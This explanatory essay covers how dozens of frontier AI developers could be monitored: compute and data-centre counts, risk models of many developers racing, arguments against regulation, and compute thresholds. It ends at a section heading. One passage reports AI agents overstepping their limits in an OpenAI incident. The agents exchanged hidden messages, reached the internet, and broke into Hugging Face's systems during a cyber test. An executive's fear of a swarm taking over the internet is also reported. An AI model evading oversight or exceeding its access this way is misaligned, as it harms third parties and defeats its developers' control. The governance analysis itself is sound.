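# Overseeing dozens of advanced AI developers: why monitoring and enforcement are hard, and which mechanisms could help

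## What there is to oversee: developers, data centres and chips

Oversight of advanced AI development means keeping the companies that build the most capable AI systems within agreed limits, and checking that they stay there. These systems are general-purpose models that can write, reason, produce software and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on their own. A handful of companies lead the field and others follow, all of them dependent on specialised chips in data centres spread over several countries. An overseer would need to know who the developers are, where their computers are and what they use them for. Outsiders can currently answer each of these questions only in part.

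An AI development centre is an organisation that trains advanced AI models (the developer), together with the places where its chips run (its sites). Developers and sites seldom match one to one, because a developer may use many sites and several developers may rent space in the same one.

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Like other current models, it is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how the program turns an input into an output. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists three technical ingredients: data, algorithms (the procedures that turn data into a working model) and computing power, or compute. Building a model also takes skilled people to combine these ingredients.

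Engineers first design the model's structure, choose its training data and decide how many times the model will go through that data. They then train the model, which takes more compute than any other step in building it. For text, the model predicts the next word, and software compares the prediction with the real word and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more likely. This repeats trillions of times. The developer then trains the model further for particular purposes, using worked examples, human ratings or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software rewards successful attempts. At this stage the model can already act, and may run code, use tools and try different ways to earn the reward.

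Running a finished model is called inference. One copy needs perhaps a few dozen chips, while a popular product needs thousands. Training and inference use much the same hardware, so an observer who sees a building full of chips can't tell which of the two they are being used for. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly in 2025 between research and development and serving users. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. Epoch AI is a research group that infers the state of AI hardware from company filings, permits and satellite images, and much of what outsiders know about the subject comes from its work.

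Two units recur, the FLOP and the H100-equivalent. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point, and total FLOP measures the size of a training run. H100-equivalents express the computing power of different AI chips as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula as the number of chips times the 8-bit operations each can perform per second, divided by the H100's figure of 1.979 × 10¹⁵. Google's TPUv7 chip is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Running at full speed for 90 days, 100,000 H100s would perform about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, though real training runs reach only part of the theoretical peak.

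### Developers, sites and jurisdictions

The phrase "dozens of AI centres" can refer to developers, computing sites or the jurisdictions that have a claim on them, and there are very different numbers of each.

There are fewer developers to oversee than data centres or chips. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers five American developers, which Epoch AI believes had more compute than any others in 2025 and 2026.

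| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Five is a minimum, because the list leaves out the leading Chinese labs. Epoch AI also regards these as frontier developers, since their models are competitive even where their chip fleets are smaller, but it has not yet estimated their compute. The list also doesn't show how many other organisations could join. Epoch notes that a developer with a million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of training runs at once on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, so each run takes some tens of thousands of H100-equivalents. *Frontier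 labs don't use most AI compute*, also by Epoch, estimates that the world had 16 million in operation at the end of 2025, enough for hundreds of such runs at once. The frontier has moved a long way since GPT-4, so most of the developers who could train a model of that size would not be among today's leaders, but a rule that covered such models could easily apply to dozens of developers.

There are far more sites. At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI listed 99 large AI data centres, whose computing equipment had a combined electrical capacity of 15.7 gigawatts. Cooling and other overheads bring the total to 20.4 gigawatts, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts. Epoch counts neighbouring buildings with the same owner or operator as one data centre, using ten kilometres as a rule of thumb for "neighbouring", so the number of buildings is higher.

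The list is also incomplete. Epoch estimated that it covered 46% of the world's deployed AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. If the missing sites were as large on average as the listed ones, the true total would be about 215 sites, with a range of 125 to 330. The missing sites are probably smaller, since Epoch looks for the big ones first, and that would make the total higher. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives the threshold for inclusion as roughly 100 megawatts at full build-out, with a lower bar outside the United States. China is the largest gap. Only three of the 86 sites on Epoch's list in September were Chinese, which Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualisation of the same data, attributes to what open sources can confirm, not to where companies are building.

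The best count of jurisdictions with AI chips comes from Vili Lehdonvirta, Zoe Jay Hawkins and Boxi Wu of the University of Oxford, who in 2025 examined the services nine large cloud companies offered. They found 225 cloud regions, each a cluster of large connected data centres, and 132 of these had AI chips. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that the 132 were in 33 countries, of which 24 had chips suited to training and nine had chips suited only to inference. OECD's *The geography of AI compute* points out that public cloud is just one of three kinds of provider. The count excludes government-funded machines and clusters that companies build for their own use.

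A data centre's location does not settle which country has authority over it either. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, describes overlapping claims by the country where a site stands, the country where its operator is based and the countries whose users store data there. Operators are based in far fewer countries than their data centres. American companies ran 87 of the 132 AI regions in the Oxford count, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. The United States and China therefore had jurisdiction over the head offices of the companies running 126 of the 132 regions, even though the data centres stood in more than thirty countries.

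### How unevenly the compute is spread

The United States hosted only 26 of those 132 regions, but that count ignores each region's size. Large clusters matter for frontier training, and in May 2025 the country had nearly three in four of all advanced AI clusters, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026). All of Europe's publicly reported major AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than a single site at New Carlisle, Indiana. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

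The largest site is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with 1,246 megawatts of IT power and about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Of the 99 sites on Epoch's list, the five largest have 28% of the IT power. Power is only a rough guide to compute. New Carlisle has more power than the Stargate site at Abilene, Texas (1,037 megawatts against 824) but less compute (about 818,000 H100-equivalents against just over a million), because the two use different chips.

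Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google held around a quarter of the world total, equivalent to about five million H100s. The owners are often not the users. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, and Anthropic uses Amazon's New Carlisle site. SpaceX builds for itself but also rents out capacity to Anthropic and Google. Epoch often cannot tell who uses a given site, or how much of it, because the companies keep their contracts secret.

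This concentration helps an overseer, because five owners could supply records covering most of the world's AI chips. But the five developers in the table used only about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, under two-fifths of the total in operation. An authority that watched only the known frontier developers would therefore miss most AI chips, including any that a new frontier developer might use.

These figures also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has been doubling about every nine months. Microsoft's planned site in Wisconsin would have 2,263 megawatts of IT power in 2028, nearly twice what Colossus 2 has now.

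### Why the demand for oversight has grown

There is no agreed list of frontier developers. On 28 July 2026, employees of competing AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its page lists 1,171 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI; and Google's head of AI safety and alignment. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, also signed, although his company is not among Epoch's five.

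The signatories said that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Nobody can predict well how much this would speed up progress, they argued, but progress might outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Society may then need to buy time, yet no company or country wants to slow down alone, and the world lacks, they wrote, "the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Pacing here means deliberately delaying when developers reach a given level of capability.

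The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option of a slowdown, not a pause now (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*). The statement sets no limit or timetable and names no institution, which probably helps explain how so many rivals could sign it. It is useful evidence because people who run frontier development said publicly that the means of coordinating a slowdown did not exist.

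A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed an incident that illustrated this worry. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its fuller account from August, traces the events back to May, when OpenAI was training research models it never meant to release. Copies of one model, working as separate agents, began leaving messages for each other in an internal store of software packages and found a way to reach the internet through it. In many of those training environments, OpenAI had not enabled messaging between agents or internet access. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May. The leaders who dealt with a resulting outage in early July did not understand its significance, and cybersecurity tests resumed.

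ExploitGym, the test at the centre of the incident, measures how well a model can break into software, and OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards to measure the model's full skill. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Agents looked elsewhere for the answers to these, and between 10 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part in the attack, and some 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to an investigation by the research institute METR that the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) summarises. The attack did not improve their scores. Many agents already had the answer they needed but continued because they had misjudged how OpenAI's software would grade it.

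The damage was modest. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and no evidence of tampering with public models. The sequence of discovery is more troubling. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July. OpenAI's staff connected the alarm to the intrusion a day later. A rule that applied only when a company releases a model would not have covered this model.

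The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents, across all the major AI companies, in which agents plainly acted against their developers' intentions. In September, Amodei (2026) cited the Hugging Face incident in *We Must Pace the Frontier* as one of two reasons he had changed his mind about how fast AI should advance. The other was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about their dangers. Now he feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This is one executive's forecast, not a measurement. He proposed placing outside evaluators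 inside each company, then setting common limits among companies in democracies, then seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. He immediately committed Anthropic to the first step.

### Why compute is the usual handle

An overseer cannot tell whether a model is safe by looking inside it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* explains that the techniques for examining a model's inner workings are still too weak to prove anything reliably to another party. It argues that outsiders can verify other things now or soon, including how much compute a developer has, where it is and how the developer divides it between training and inference.

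Sastry and colleagues gave the standard justification for this approach in 2024, though they credit T. Hwang with an early outline from 2018. They started from the enormous amounts of compute that frontier models need. A model's error tends to fall smoothly, following a power law, as its developer increases compute, data and model size. Since about 2010, the compute used to train the largest models has doubled roughly every six months. They then compared compute with the other things an authority might try to control.

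| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements, based on the physical features of large clusters, which draw a great deal of power, need industrial cooling and fill buildings the size of several football fields. The AI supercomputer that Sastry and colleagues used as an example had 20,000 H100s and drew about 25 megawatts. Colossus 2 has about fifty times that capacity, so the largest clusters have become easier to detect since they wrote.

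Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can refuse to let others use it, if necessary by unplugging it, and because a chip busy with one job cannot do another. By contrast, anyone who has a published algorithm or a leaked set of weights can easily copy it, and deleting the original does not remove the copies. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Chips can also be counted, and their speeds are known. Their supply chain is narrow, too. TSMC of Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

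Sastry and colleagues acknowledged several limits to overseeing compute. Finding a data centre does not reveal what runs inside it. Some dangerous models, particularly specialised ones, may need little compute, and better algorithms steadily reduce the amount needed for any given capability. Developers might also spread training over many smaller sites. Because close monitoring could expose private data or commercial secrets and give the monitor a great deal of power, the researchers wanted controls to cover only industrial-scale computing. An authority can use compute to decide where to look and can withhold it from developers, but can learn little from it about whether a particular model is dangerous.

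### The overseer's tasks

The overseer therefore first needs a rule that distinguishes covered activity from the rest, such as a compute threshold, an amount of compute above which the rule applies. It then has to count the chips to learn how much compute each developer could use. At declared sites, which developers or owners have reported to it, the overseer has to check each workload, the particular job that a set of chips is running, because it could be a forbidden training run or ordinary service to customers. Verification, or checking that another party is keeping to a rule, also has to reach inside the company, because a single team may hold evidence like that of May 2026. Someone also has to search for undeclared sites, which owners have kept from the overseer. When a developer breaks the rule, the overseer has to respond before the developer gains what it broke the rule to get.

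## Why each additional developer makes control harder

The risk from a group of AI developers depends largely on how many there are and how likely each one is to have a serious breach in a given year. A breach might be a model that escapes its developer's control, a theft of model weights, or a secret training run above an agreed limit. Each new developer adds to the count and may also make a breach at every developer more likely, because developers under more competitive pressure take less care and the same inspectors have more to watch.

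### The weakest link

Call the number of developers N and each one's yearly chance of a serious breach p. If breaches are independent of one another, all N developers get through the year without one with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one breach is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose p is 2%, a figure chosen only for illustration, since nobody has measured the real rate. Three developers then have a 6% chance of at least one breach in a year, ten have 18% and thirty have 45%. For thirty developers to pose the same risk as three, an overseer would have to cut each one's chance tenfold, to about 0.2%. The risk also builds up over time, reaching 45% for three developers after ten years, so keeping the group small only delays a breach unless p falls in the meantime.

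Developers differ in how likely they are to have a breach, so the calculation multiplies each one's chance of avoiding one. A single careless developer with a 20% yearly chance of a breach adds as much risk as eleven developers with a 2% chance each. If three leaders have a 2% chance each and 27 smaller followers have only 0.2% each, the total risk is 11%, compared with 45% if all 30 had a 2% chance. The number of developers alone can therefore mislead in either direction, and an overseer reduces risk most by finding the careless ones.

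Breaches may also have common causes, such as a flaw in widely used software or a shared training method. METR's record of incidents at all the major AI companies suggests that some causes are shared. If p is 1% in nine years out of ten and 11% in the other, it still averages 2%. The yearly chance of at least one breach among thirty developers falls from 45% to 33%, but a bad year brings more than three breaches on average. If breaches were perfectly correlated, the chance would stay at 2% however many developers there were, but all of them would fail at once. Correlation makes years with breaches rarer but worse, which matters to an overseer with only enough staff to handle one emergency at a time.

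Leicht and Singer (2026) note in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that not all of the frontier industry supports pacing. Leicht argues that if even one major developer defects from an agreement to slow down, almost as much risk remains.

### When well-meaning developers disagree

A group can take a harmful action even when none of its members is careless or acting in bad faith. The same formula appears in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), where every agent wants what is best for everyone. Each of N agents can take an action alone, and does so only if it believes the action does more good than harm. No agent knows the action's true value, V, so each relies on an estimate equal to V plus a random error. If the action is harmful, someone will still take it when even one agent's error is large enough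 to make its estimate positive.

Let F(x) be the probability that an error is smaller than x. A single agent acts wrongly with probability 1 − F(−V). In a group of N agents, the most optimistic one determines whether anyone acts, and the probability that at least one acts wrongly is 1 − F(−V)^N. If errors follow a normal distribution and the harm equals one standard deviation of those errors, this probability is 16% for one agent, about 50% for four, and over 99% for thirty.

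One of their historical cases is the hydrogen bomb. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and all of them had kept the secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was fueling the Cold War. An AI developer faces a similar choice when it considers training a risky model or publishing its weights, and only the training is easy to reverse.

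A single party can also block anything that needs everybody's consent. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of treaties that take effect only once every signatory has ratified them. A larger group is therefore more likely to contain someone who takes a harmful step, and more likely to contain someone who blocks the agreement that would have prevented it.

Agents who understand the problem can correct for it by asking what the action would be worth if everyone else had judged it harmful. In one version of the model, with values and errors both measured in standard deviations, an agent should act only if its estimate is above 0.54 when there are two agents, and above 1 when there are four. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues similarly that the curse is not a flaw in agents themselves. But to make the correction, each developer must know roughly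 how many others face the same decision, and developers keep their unreleased models secret. The correction also assumes that developers are acting for the common good, which competition makes harder.

### How competition erodes safety

The calculations so far treat p as fixed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of why p might rise with the number of developers. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

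Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When the maximum capability μ is high, skill varies widely between teams, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

Take the simplest case, in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. The cost is an extra ε of disaster risk, but only if the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost:

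se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1

Safety falls as n rises because each team becomes less likely to win, and a team that expects to lose has little reason to worry about how safe its own AI would be. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With e = 1 and μ = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

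| What each team knows | 2 teams | 5 teams | 30 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 93% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 94% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 94% |

The percentages depend entirely on the chosen values and are not a forecast, but the direction of the effect is informative. The first few additional teams add the most risk. Going from two teams to five raises the risk about as much as adding the next 25. When nobody's capability is known, it raises the risk nearly twice as much as adding those 25.

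Knowledge also raises the risk in this table. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by e, so the leader is less cautious when a rival is close behind. This complicates oversight, because an overseer has to gather information. Developers can report their progress to the overseer in confidence, but publishing it might speed up the race. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust each other, and that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and μ are both low.

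They found one exception to the rule that more teams mean more danger. When teams know only their own capability and μ is high, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. This exception matters little when there are dozens of teams. At e = 0.5, five teams are safer than two once μ exceeds about 3.8, but thirty are safer than two only above about 17, where the probability of disaster is below 0.3% with either two or thirty teams.

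Today's leading developers are very close in capability. *The Epoch Brief* reported in October that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were tied for first on Epoch AI's combined measure of capability, with Google closer to the front than at any time since February (Mantell and Stewart 2026). Taken literally, the racing model predicts that a leader with no lead takes no precautions. Real developers do take precautions, which points to factors the model leaves out: customers, courts, regulators, reputations, and the chance to make agreements. The model also assumes a single race with a single winner.

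Amodei describes one way that competition among developers can help. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November 2026, he writes that when new recruits join because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then tend to become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top", while accepting that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom. His evidence is his own hiring experience, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion, but the mechanism is plausible and depends on having several competing employers.

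### Why nobody wants to slow down alone

A developer that slows down alone loses customers, staff and influence. The public gains little if a rival reaches the same capability a few weeks later, perhaps with weaker precautions. So even a developer that thinks the whole field is moving too fast may reasonably carry on. Wagman (2026) applies the same reasoning to countries in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, arguing that restraint makes sense for each side only if it is confident enough that the other is restrained too.

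Recent events fit this description. Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier companies had signed the call for pacing tools by mid-September 2026, according to Leicht and Singer, yet China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's appeal as "fearmongering". The Speaker of the US House warned that curbing AI too sharply could leave China ahead (AFP, *US House Speaker warns curbing AI too sharply could leave China ahead*, 2026). Amodei rejects a halt, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects China to refuse any deal that would keep it permanently in second place. The Center for American Progress, a Washington policy institute, argues that research on controlling AI needs time more than anything else, and these pressures leave little of it.

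Some people think the United States has more freedom than this suggests. *America First*, a newsletter essay responding to the pacing statement, argues that only one country can produce a frontier model and considers whether that country could therefore set the pace alone. That depends on how far behind the followers are.

### How followers join

Followers can build on others' work. Koonin (2026) points out in *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution working paper, that researchers have published the main ingredients of a capable model, including the basic network design, training on human feedback and the laws that relate performance to scale. Many developers also release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, lists Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu among them.

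The best open-weight models trail the leading closed models by months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days since a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights in early November 2026, and 93 days behind on 3 December. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on that date. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a similar figure of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that open and closed models can complete.

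The gap seems a little wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives that estimate for Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Britain's AI Security Institute put two slightly older open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. That trend suggests that followers are catching up. Barry's figures and the institute's are hard to combine because the two studies used different models and tests. All of these estimates compare publicly available models. Raschka notes that developers may have had stronger models in private for some time, in which case the true lead is longer.

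Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model worked backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users. Its weights were already public, so no overseer could have withdrawn them.

Downloading a model does not make an organisation a frontier developer. It lets the organisation skip training that model, which is the most expensive step, but does not provide the chips or the full recipe for training the next one. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

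Followers add more to the danger if models become dangerous at a fixed level of skill, for example in designing attacks on software. The number of organisations with such a model then keeps growing after the first one appears, and society has only until followers catch up to prepare. Followers matter less if the main danger is that a leader automates its own research and widens its lead. The followers' lag also limits how long a leader could pause alone. On Raschka's figures, a follower that kept up its pace would match today's best public model in about three months, though it might slow down too if it relies on imitating the leader.

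### More developers, same inspectors

Oversight requires inspectors, and their number does not rise with the number of developers. A staff of sixty could station twenty inspectors at each of three developers, enough for a permanent presence, but only two at each of thirty. If the inspectors instead visited sites in pairs for a week at a time, each of the world's roughly 215 large AI data centres would have inspectors present about one week in seven.

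Some of the work also does not get faster with practice. Developers use different chips, write their own software for running them and keep different kinds of records, so an inspector who knows one company well has to learn much of the next from scratch. Laws also differ between countries, so an inspector who could demand access in one would have to request it in another. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a Chinese system of mandatory registration and testing of models, backed by technical standards. Koonin reports that a June 2026 executive order in the United States set up only a voluntary arrangement for sharing frontier models with federal evaluators and ruled out interpreting it as a licensing requirement.

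Governments can pool their staff. British and American institutes jointly tested a Chinese model, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Testers can examine an open-weight model without its developer's help, but they learn nothing that way about models the developer has not released. For those, AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes combining digital records with inspectors who work on site and question employees, as they do at banks and nuclear plants. Software can read records from thirty companies more cheaply than people can, but people still have to judge what it finds and question employees.

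A common inspectorate at least reduces the number of access agreements needed. Thirty developers inspecting one another directly would need 435, one for each pair, whereas a common inspectorate would need only thirty.

### Koonin's case against regulating development

Koonin, a former US under secretary for science, thinks better inspection cannot solve the underlying problem. He accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI within their borders, but argues that regulating its development worldwide is different because "dozens of nations and hundreds of institutions" take part.

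He mainly compares AI with nuclear weapons. A bomb programme needs rare materials and enrichment plants or reactors, which inspectors can visit, count and detect from a distance. Even so, Iraq, North Korea and Libya evaded inspectors for periods. AI developers use commercially available chips, in buildings that could equally be used to serve advertisements or forecast the weather, and the finished product is a file that takes seconds to copy.

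Even if inspectors overcame all this, countries would still have reasons to cheat. Koonin notes that governments have repeatedly missed or abandoned their commitments on greenhouse gases once the costs became visible, and AI offers military advantages as well as economic ones. Outsiders could check compliance in open societies but not in closed ones, so a treaty would give countries that broke it an advantage over those that kept it. Restraint would also be unpopular at home. Most countries give up little by not building nuclear weapons, whereas limits on AI could deprive them of better diagnoses, new medicines and higher harvests. Doctors, farmers and teachers would have reason to object, and Koonin doubts that any government could resist them indefinitely.

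These difficulties reinforce one another, and all of them get worse as the number of developers grows. Koonin argues that bank supervision works because a bank needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. An AI company that found supervision intolerable "could relocate, distribute, or open-source". The supervisor might be left closely watching a few honest developers while others carried on elsewhere, with the best open models only months behind. Strict rules would then have made the honest developers lose their lead without stopping the technology from spreading.

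Koonin would require developers in the United States to keep detailed safety records for confidential government review, strengthen defences against AI-enabled attacks, and keep American companies in the lead. He also favours narrow international agreements on uses with few benefits, such as designing biological weapons.

His argument is weakest on what inspectors can detect. His example of an undetectable project is a 70-billion-parameter model trained on a rented cluster, which is far smaller than the 405-billion-parameter model Meta released back in 2024. Even a training run on the scale of GPT-4 takes thousands of advanced chips, and the largest sites are visible from space. Someone can modify a downloaded model in a bedroom but cannot train a frontier model there. He is right, though, that finding a site does not reveal what its chips are doing.

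Relocation is also harder than he implies. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. A frontier developer that left America would struggle to find comparable capacity, so the authorities have leverage over it, mainly through the few companies that own most of the chips. But this concentration doesn't help against a developer that publishes its weights, because it can do that without moving any chips.

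Authoritarian countries also have rules. The Carnegie Endowment calls China's AI regulations the most extensive and detailed in the world and says they did not dramatically slow innovation. Chinese developers therefore answer to a regulator, but foreigners cannot easily confirm what it requires or finds. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification could let countries keep shared commitments with more confidence in each other. This would address one of the reasons Koonin gives for cheating, the fear that the other side is already cheating, but the military and economic temptations would remain.

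### What many developers make easier

With more developers, there are more people who might notice a breach. Leicht suggests that companies could investigate one another, alongside government agencies and independent evaluators. Rivals understand the technology and have a motive to investigate thoroughly, but they also have motives to exaggerate and to learn trade secrets. Leicht also notes that some people think the president could use antitrust law to stop companies from coordinating.

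The weakest-link formula also applies to witnesses, since each additional developer raises the chance that at least one rival notices a breach. Suppose again that each developer has a 2% yearly chance of a breach, and that each of its rivals independently has a 10% chance of spotting it. The chance of at least one unnoticed breach in a year is about 5% with three developers but only about 3% with thirty, because 29 rivals would together miss few breaches. If each rival's chance of spotting a breach is 2% instead, the chance of an unnoticed breach is about 6% with three developers and 29% with thirty. Whether a large field is easier or harder to watch therefore depends heavily on how much developers can see of each other, and at present they see little of what happens inside a competitor. Noticing a breach also does not undo it. Hugging Face noticed OpenAI's agents only after they had broken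 in.

The unilateralist's curse can be beneficial when the action is a good one. If the public should be warned of a danger, a larger group is more likely to include someone willing to do it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum essay replying to Bostrom and colleagues, goes further and argues that acting alone is beneficial on the whole. That may be true of whistleblowing, but it is harder to accept for releasing a model's weights, which nobody can recall.

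Having more developers also means more attempts to make AI safe. The Carnegie Endowment expects that future advances in testing and safety could come from China as easily as from the United States, and that both would gain by sharing them. Several developers also spread power more widely than one would. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, which would ease the race, but a single project would put the most capable AI under one management, with no competitor to challenge its claims or offer its staff another job. Having many developers does not guarantee that power is widely spread, since thirty developers that rent compute from the same five owners could all lose it if those owners, or the government above them, cut it off.

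## Choosing a rule that can be checked everywhere

An overseer can enforce only what it can measure, and with dozens of developers the same measurement has to work at all of them. There is no agreement yet on what to measure. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, writes that no one knows what pacing would mean in practice, and that endorsing the idea is much easier than defending any of the flawed mechanisms for it. Of the rules in this table, governments already use compute thresholds, and researchers and AI companies have proposed the others.

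| Rule | What it measures | What the overseer has to check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Total FLOP used to train a model | Chip records for each training run | Better algorithms need less compute |
| Limit on pretraining loss | How well a model predicts text before further training | Every new base model, on shared test text | Misses gains from later training |
| Capability limit | Test scores of the finished model | Whether the tests drew out the model's full ability | The model already exists |
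| Cap on capabilities compute | Share of a developer's compute spent on improving AI | Every large workload and its purpose | Staff can relabel work |
| Approval before training | Planned training runs | That no unapproved run is under way | Research continues while runs wait |
| Delay before internal use | Age or capability of the models that do AI research | Which model each internal job uses | Staff can turn to other companies' models |

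### Compute thresholds

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) compares this threshold with the 10²⁶ FLOP in a US executive order that President Trump has revoked. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also use 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026).

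An inspector can work out a model's total in two ways:

FLOP ≈ number of chips × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved × seconds of training

FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Tokens are the word fragments that software splits text into. The second formula multiplies by 6 because each weight takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four when the software works out how to adjust that weight. Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter model from 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. The formula covers only pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. But a developer that wanted to understate the computation in that stage would have to falsify both its chip records and its description of the model so that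 they matched.

These calculations are the same in every country and for every developer, and an authority can do them before a run begins. But total FLOP measures only the amount of computation, and the link between computation and capability keeps changing. Caputo warned early in 2025 that laws based on the scale of pretraining would become less effective as companies turned to other methods, such as having a model reason at length before it answers. The slowdown in pretraining that he discussed has since reversed, but thresholds have weakened anyway, mainly because training has become much more efficient.

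### What cheaper training does to a threshold

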